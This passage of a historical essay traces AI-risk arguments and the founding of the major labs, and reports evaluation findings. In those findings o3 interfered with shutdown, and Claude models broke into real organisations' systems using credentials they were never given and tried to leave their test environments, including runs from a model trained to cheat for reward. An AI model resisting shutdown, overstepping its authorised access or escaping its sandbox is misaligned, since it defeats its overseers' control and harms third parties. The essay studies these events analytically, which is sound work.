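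Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly in the same year. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought o3 was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that some other models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered despite clearer instructions.

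The DeepMind result is evidence against a fixed desire to survive. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom, who predicted that a machine would resist shutdown to complete its task. Under Omohundro's definition, designers can also counteract a drive, and one clear sentence was enough to do so in o3's case.

### The break-ins of 2026

Later evidence came from accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three cases found among 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target. The testers had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth case. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. In that incident, according to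 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had inferred too much from what the models wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic diagnosed two faults: reasoning biased towards carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

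Parts of the record fit instrumental convergence. To complete its exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts that nobody had given it and used another organisation's credentials. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would, without malice, take resources in this way to help it play chess.

Other parts do not fit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to escape oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test kept it running. It broke into somebody else's system only after that. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but proceeded on the assumption that it had permission. When researchers replayed the episode, it acted against the company in 69% of runs. The figure fell to 23% when the company's system displayed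 a notice forbidding access, and to zero after a direct instruction from the operator.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. This looks more like momentum than the careful planning Bostrom described.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of such situations and ran its newer models through them:

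| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. Anthropic was also judging its own products, but it has given METR, an outside evaluation group, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

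The company could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that the attempts to leave the test environment arose because training had rewarded cheating, which fits the reward-seeking experiments with o3. In another simulation, modelled on an attack by another company's AI, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs.

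## The debate over how fast AI would improve itself, 2008 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed since 1998 about how much time people would have to notice and correct a machine's faults. In late 2008 they debated it again in dozens of posts on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, which Yudkowsky's institute later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

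Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected enormous changes, but the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) noted that they differed drastically over how these would come about. Hanson expected cheap software copies of human minds to remake the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would design a cleverer AI, which would design a cleverer one still, until within weeks or even hours the latest AI could take over the world.

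### Hanson on tools that improve tools

Hanson started with tools that people use to improve other tools. When tool A helps them improve B, and B helps them improve A, both can get better quickly for a while. He thought that such bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company called UberTool, which collects such tools, keeps its main improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

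The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a skilled team and had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds wouldn't need such a community too.

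Hanson also argued from past eras of growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth more than 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought growth could become this fast, but he called it unlikely that one project would keep the gains, since farming and industry had spread to many groups. He thought they had spread mainly because knowledge had become harder to keep secret.

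### Yudkowsky on brains that improve brains

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of things that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, such as leaks of information and dependence on suppliers. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to produce. In his view this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. His wider argument ran roughly like this:

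1. Natural selection improved brains for hundreds of millions of years by much the same slow, blind procedure.
2. A few million years of it separate people from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, and people can do science while chimpanzees cannot. So fairly small changes to a brain can have huge effects.
3. People used their brains to improve their tools and knowledge, and progress sped up. But they could not redesign the brains themselves.
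4. An AI could redesign its own program, and each improvement would help it find the next.
5. The first project whose AI found improvements faster than they ran out would pull away before anyone could copy it.

Premise 2 draws on a single case, and it is unclear how closely evolution's difficulties resemble an engineer's. Premise 5 also requires the gains to come mostly from software or from computers the AI can get quickly, because new chip factories take years to build. Hanson complained that nobody had tested ideas like recursion on ordinary examples of growth before applying them to an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky answered that the ordinary examples all came from a world where brains stayed the same, so they could not show what happens when brains change.

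Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb to discover better rules, including rules for finding rules. It won a national war-game tournament in 1981 but later ran out of useful discoveries. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and he then built Cyc, a store of common-sense facts. Hanson agreed with Lenat that knowledge matters more than clever design, and argued that knowledge takes a long time to gather and is easy to trade. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled because its ability to improve itself was too shallow.

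The two debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York, in June 2011 (the date is from LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave this little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. He now thought the two disagreed over whether there were still a few big insights about thinking in general for one team to discover.

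### The equation behind the argument

Good had simply asserted that machines designing better machines would cause an explosion. A short equation shows what he left open:

dI/dt = k × Iʳ

Here, I is a machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the initial growth rate. The exponent r stands for the returns to self-improvement. If intelligence doubles, it grows 2ʳ times as fast. Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

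| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

All three machines start out improving at the same speed. With r = 0.5, intelligence I equals (1 + 0.05t)² after t years, so it keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, I equals e^(0.1t) and doubles about every seven years. With r = 1.5, I equals 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which grows without limit as t approaches 20. No real machine can be infinitely intelligent, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then.

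The exponent r depends on how much faster cleverer machines do research and how much harder the remaining improvements get to find. The dispute about an explosion is mainly over the second effect. Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation, in which each doubling took half as long as the one before, assumed that difficulty stays constant, which makes r equal to 2. Hanson replied that each doubling might need twice as much thought as the last, which would make r equal to 1.

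In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame the problem as one of returns on investment. He compared an AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the figure had been 1.0006 even without the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Fermi had calculated that the reactor would pass the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. He could do this because he understood uranium atoms, but nobody understood thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for an AI.

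He sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each increase in intelligence needs exponentially more computing, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. In "combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single machine dominates it. In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, works out how proteins fold and emails DNA designs to laboratories to build molecular factories.

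Historical evidence could not settle which value of r was right. There was no example of a brain that redesigned itself, and people, money and computers had all increased along with knowledge, so nobody could isolate the effect of intelligence. Nor was there an agreed unit for I, and if it were measured on a logarithmic scale, the r = 1 column above would become a straight line. Yudkowsky therefore wanted each side to state its growth curve and say which historical facts would refute it. He did not think anyone could yet calculate when an explosion would happen.

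### Christiano's case for a slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave the slower view a measurable definition in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

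Christiano's main argument is that before somebody builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI will already be very valuable, and people will use it to make money and to do AI research. The world will therefore be changing rapidly before superintelligence arrives, and superintelligence will give its maker a smaller lead than it otherwise would. Christiano replied to the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that natural selection had not selected for scientific ability, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to miss a small change that brings a huge gain.

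The argument fails if some ability hardly works until its last part is in place. For example, a nuclear reactor just below the critical point produces far less energy than one just above it. Christiano thought such jumps were possible but uncommon in technology.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term event on which their predictions differed. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view only slightly, because he had given the event about twice the probability Christiano had, and both had thought it unlikely.

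### What the companies' own records show

By autumn 2026, AI wrote much of the code at the companies developing it, so researchers could look for the feedback Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, thought recursive self-improvement had begun. In an interview published at the end of November, he credited advances in it for faster development and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He meant AI that helps develop later AI, under human oversight. His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, and heavy spending could explain part of the gain. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was putting about $205 billion into AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026.

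The evaluation group METR looked for the same feedback at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the staff's rough guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

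The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

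The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist instead attributes the acceleration to a new training method, arguing that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and that AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. On this account, Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. A boost from a new method would end, while one from AI assistance could grow as the assistants improve.

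OpenAI's records show a still sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures their error in predicting text before any later training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

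Part of the contrast that makes this look like an explosion comes from how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

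A more direct test is whether AI can improve AI more cheaply than people can. METR's results in July 2026, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, were modest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed costs people about $2,500. With budgets of up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, and two older models made no real gain. METR estimated that even the best of the six models it tested was cheaper than people only for budgets of up to about $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. METR (2026) warns that AI agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve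 the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

These measurements do not give a value for r. If only intelligence had changed, a doubling of Anthropic's percentage growth rate would imply an r above 1, but new training methods also change k. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one rival explanation. Separating the remaining explanations would require tracking the growth rate over several more generations of models.

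### Who foresaw what

Hanson was right that no single project would dominate the technology at this stage. OpenAI led for a while after 2024, Anthropic then caught up, and Google has remained a serious rival. These companies also depend on suppliers, as Hanson expected. Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could grow. But he added that commercial pressure now kept companies from sharing research as openly as before, which weakens Hanson's reason for expecting the gains to spread.

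Hanson was less accurate about how powerful AI would arrive and when. He expected uploads to come first, and they did not. In 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced towards human ability in 20 years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way, which implied another two to four centuries. His emphasis on content was partly right. Models need to absorb an enormous amount of it, but a general learning procedure collects it from text in months, without the decades Lenat spent writing facts by hand.

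That procedure is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, a fairly simple design with very broad abilities. But he had imagined a project pulling ahead through insight, while the leading companies have needed vast computing power and thousands of people. His example of protein folding also turned out to be a poor one, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow program that could not improve itself, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. Yudkowsky has since accepted that deep learning became general faster and earlier than his 2008 arguments suggested.

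Christiano's account best fits the years up to 2026, when imperfect models became valuable, attracted huge investment and began to help with research while people still did the parts that mattered most. His economic test remains open because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks AI can handle are still much shorter than the fastest forecasts require.

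Yudkowsky was most confident in his prediction about machines well above von Neumann's level, and less sure what would happen below it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads METR's report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR saw no clear obstacle to faster progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

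## From forums to investors and laboratories, 2006 to 2021

Few people read the takeoff debate in 2008, but several wealthy people had begun to take an interest in the circle around it. Through them and the researchers they met there, the community's ideas reached DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Donation records, conference programmes and emails document some of this, but accounts of who introduced whom mostly come from people's recollections years later.

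### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

In February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Facebook's first outside investor, offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 in matching funds. He also joined the institute's advisory board, took part in its first Singularity Summit at Stanford that May, and put up half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*.

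AI was one of several unusual causes that Thiel supported. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where he promised to match donations of up to $1,000 from each guest to each of eight organisations. They included the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute, Humanity+ and a group that wanted to build settlements at sea. About 200 people came, so the offer could have cost him about $1.6 million.

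The Summits ran every year until 2012 and brought the community together with people who had never read its mailing lists. The programme for the institute's last Summit listed Vinge, Kurzweil and Hanson alongside the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and Google's research director, Peter Norvig. Another speaker was Chris Olah, whom Fortune's *Peter Thiel* identifies as a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah was therefore in this circle nine years before Anthropic existed, though the programme is not evidence that the Summit drew him into AI. The institute then sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded.

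### How DeepMind found its first backers

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, when both were researchers in London. They founded DeepMind there with Mustafa Suleyman in September 2010. Neuron Makers says that no serious person at the time wrote "general intelligence" in a business plan.

DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists a talk he gave at the 2010 Summit on using neuroscience to build AGI. Accounts of the events around the talk rest on recollection. The Substack article *Book Review* retells the version in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, who invested. Hassabis has said that he caught Thiel's attention by talking about chess.

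Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), and also drew on Suleyman and on rivals. The Spectator's *Sam Alton* likewise credits Yudkowsky with a part in the introduction. The story is probably broadly right, but nobody has published a letter or email from 2010 that confirms it.

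Thiel was betting on something the people around him thought was decades away. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president at the time, told Shapira in August 2026 that he used to think an AI catastrophe was about equally likely at any point in the century, with slightly more weight on 2030 to 2045, the period "everyone was already talking about". He was recalling views he had held well over a decade earlier, but they agree with surviving written forecasts, such as those from the 2009 AGI conference.

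By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to put more money into DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, calls the second reason bizarre. That reason makes more sense if Thiel had noticed AlexNet's victory that autumn and the sudden interest of large companies.

Hassabis met Elon Musk in 2012 at a conference that Thiel organised, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*. Musk told him that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work only if AI did not follow people there, and Musk later invested in DeepMind, according to Business Insider, citing The New York Times. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype, also invested. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky.

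Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Musk tried to buy it himself. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis wanted Google's computers and thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk opposed the sale to Google but may have helped bring it about by boasting of his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis did share its hope that a single project without serious rivals would be the safest way to build superintelligence. He imagined elite scientists working together in seclusion, an idea modelled partly on the Manhattan Project and partly on *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who defends humanity. He has also adopted the crowd's vocabulary. In June 2026 he told a Stanford audience that people would one day realise they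 had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### Bostrom's institute and his book

In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he and his colleagues could study superintelligence as academics. His *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, although it reads like a philosophy text. Musk told his Twitter followers to read it and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Both men wrote within a year of its publication, so this evidence of its influence does not rely on later recollections.

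The book also drew criticism from outside computing. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom and most writers before him treated hostile machines as a technical failure and ignored the economy that would produce them. Pueyo, an ecologist, supposed that engineers had solved the technical problem and that machines served companies perfectly. What a company keeps for itself is, in simplified form:

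retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − wear and tear − taxes

Companies that keep more can grow faster and displace the others, so competition pushes down everything subtracted on the right. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines do all the work. Payments to investors also fall to nothing, because companies that paid no dividends would outgrow those that did. Shareholders could become rich in Hanson's economy of uploads, but in Pueyo's even they lose. The result depends on governments not intervening and on technology overcoming almost every other limit, so it is a thought experiment and not a forecast. But it shows that a good outcome would take more than getting machines to obey their owners.

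### What deep-learning researchers thought

People who trained neural networks had mostly not considered the question. David Krueger, who had already come across the community's arguments online, started a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. He recalls expecting that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or would not have thought about it much. With a few exceptions, the last was true. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

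*Superintelligence* forced AI researchers to respond. Krueger remembers nearly all of them being annoyed by the press coverage, which they considered ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and said that people read too much science fiction. He also argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. When Krueger defended the "alarmists" on the research group's mailing list, the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

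Krueger has campaigned on AI risk ever since, and his account makes his opponents look careless. But he reproduces the email he sent at the time, and Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about the same risks.

Researchers who doubted that AGI would be dangerous did not always doubt that it was possible. Pueyo cites a 2012–2013 survey of AI experts whose median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom helped run the survey, and some respondents came from AGI conferences, so it probably overstates how widely the profession shared these expectations.

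### The Puerto Rico conference

Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it invited both sides to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. The guests included Vinge, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky from the older community, and Hassabis, Legg and the neural-network researcher Ilya Sutskever from the laboratories. Musk also attended and soon afterwards gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, also lists a grant to the institute for reducing risks from AI.

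The organisers published an open letter with a list of research priorities. Its main message was the mild one that AI should be beneficial as well as capable, but the list included, further down, a version of Omohundro's argument about self-protection. The list also used the word "corrigible" for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down, and cited a paper in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues called the problem "wide-open". Krueger thought the organisers had deliberately left out the urgency to win wider support. The approach worked, and established AI researchers signed a document containing ideas that many of them had dismissed as science fiction.

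### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's founding is the best documented of the three, because Musk later sued his co-founders and the dispute made many of their emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In 1993 Vinge had made a similar argument against national bans.

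Musk already disliked Google's control of DeepMind. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and then used what they heard to help start a competitor. Hassabis saw it that way and was angry. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and Thiel was again among the backers.

The emails show the founders using the community's concepts when they made decisions. In January 2016 they discussed "Should AI Be Open?", a post by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Sutskever wrote that Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", in which publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that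 they wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", whether by Hassabis or Musk himself.

The emails were written at the time, which makes them better evidence than interviews, but the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to use. They also show ordinary commercial motives. In an October 2022 email that Willison reproduces, Altman proposed releasing a small model partly to make it harder for new competitors to get funding.

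### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It had sources outside AI, including the philosopher Peter Singer's writing on poverty, but it overlapped with the rationalists from the start. Its donors eventually gave far more than Thiel had.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | More than $1.6 million in total |
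| Jaan Tallinn, in his own name | MIRI | $1.6 million in total |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $15.9 million in total |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |

The Thiel figure comes from Live Forever Club, the other two MIRI totals from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, and the OpenAI grant from Timelines Wiki. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to MIRI, the community's oldest institute, but it gave eight times as much in the same year to OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI.

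Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had known the arguments for years. In 2011, GiveWell recorded a conversation about AI safety among him, Karnofsky and Tallinn.

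The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They have said that they wanted a company that took safety more seriously, though OpenAI's leaders might describe the dispute differently. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also took part.

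### Did the warnings speed up AGI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He gave three reasons: Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (full message reprinted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who had accused AI companies of endangering everyone, but he was also describing how his own company began.

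The claim about DeepMind fits Mallaby's account. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check, since Altman gave competition with Google as the reason for starting it in his email of May 2015. Yudkowsky could still have shaped the decision indirectly, because Altman admired *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work.

The technical methods came from outside the community. In an interview excerpted in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), Hassabis credited a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with reviving neural networks, and considered reinforcement learning equally important. AlexNet needed chips designed for video games and a large collection of labelled photographs. By the end of 2013 Google had hired Hinton, and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer,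 the network design behind today's language models.

These researchers did not need a vision of superintelligence to motivate them. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but when Bostrom asked why he continued his research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Large companies would therefore almost certainly have trained powerful neural networks in the 2010s even without the Singularity Institute.

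The community probably led some companies to aim openly at AGI earlier and to compete harder. DeepMind raised money two years before AlexNet, from investors attracted by its unfashionable goal. People who feared AGI in somebody else's hands then founded competitors. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with the technology, and the Amodeis started Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI enough. According to Mallaby, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in 2022 after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

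Belief in AGI may also have affected how much companies were willing to spend. DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, underestimated the gains from larger models around 2019, and fell behind for a time. OpenAI's founders had set out to build AGI and were more willing to bet on larger models. Google had the computers and the transformer and could have made the same bet, though perhaps some years later.

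None of this supports the words "than anyone else", since Hinton and the engineers who made suitable chips have much stronger claims. An effect of a few years is plausible, but nobody can measure it. Some members of LessWrong have argued that the effect was good on balance, because without these laboratories AGI might have come from banks or advertising companies whose leaders had never thought about the danger.

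Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and points out that Musk and Altman set off much of it for reasons that had nothing to do with China, the rival that people now usually cite. The reviewer thinks treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons show that even countries more hostile to each other can cooperate.

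## The old arguments and today's trained models, 2016 to 2026

The companies that this circle helped to start trained very large neural networks on human writing, rather than building the machine its members had described. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that people would design part by part, with a stated goal and the ability to rewrite its own code.

| | The machine the canon expected | A language model of 2026 |
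|---|---|---|
| Construction | Programmers design a fairly compact program | A training program adjusts billions of weights |
| Goal | Programmers write it down | Training shapes behaviour, and nobody can read a goal off the weights |
| Early knowledge of people | Little | Much of what people have published |
| Self-improvement | The machine rewrites its own code | Companies train a successor, with growing help from AI |

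### Which arguments need the older design

The change most weakens stories about AI that obeys instructions literally. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out everything else he cared about. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail in this way. He later recalled that people on LessWrong around 2015 had often imagined that programmers might type a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, in Python or C++. Language models take instructions in ordinary sentences and usually act on what the person meant.

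Rapid self-rewriting also looks harder for a trained model. Its weights are a long list of numbers that its makers cannot read as a design, and the model has no obvious way to do so either. A model can help with the research that produces its successor, but that research takes experiments and computers. The claim that a machine would protect its goal is also weaker if the machine has no settled goal. A language model can play many characters, and it is unclear whether any goal stays the same in all of them.

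Other arguments still apply to trained models. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not depend on how companies build them. Instrumental convergence applies to any system that plans well enough to bring about an outcome, whether a programmer wrote its goal or training produced it. Trained networks also add a difficulty, because their developers cannot check for a wrong goal by reading what they wrote, as Yudkowsky's programmers could have.

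### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky had illustrated the complexity of human values with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is in a burning building, and he has a device called an Outcome Pump that brings about whatever he specifies. He wishes for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. He could add that she must be alive, then that she must be unhurt, but no short wish covers everything he wants for her.

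Barnett thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, counted against the way MIRI had used this point. His argument went roughly as follows:

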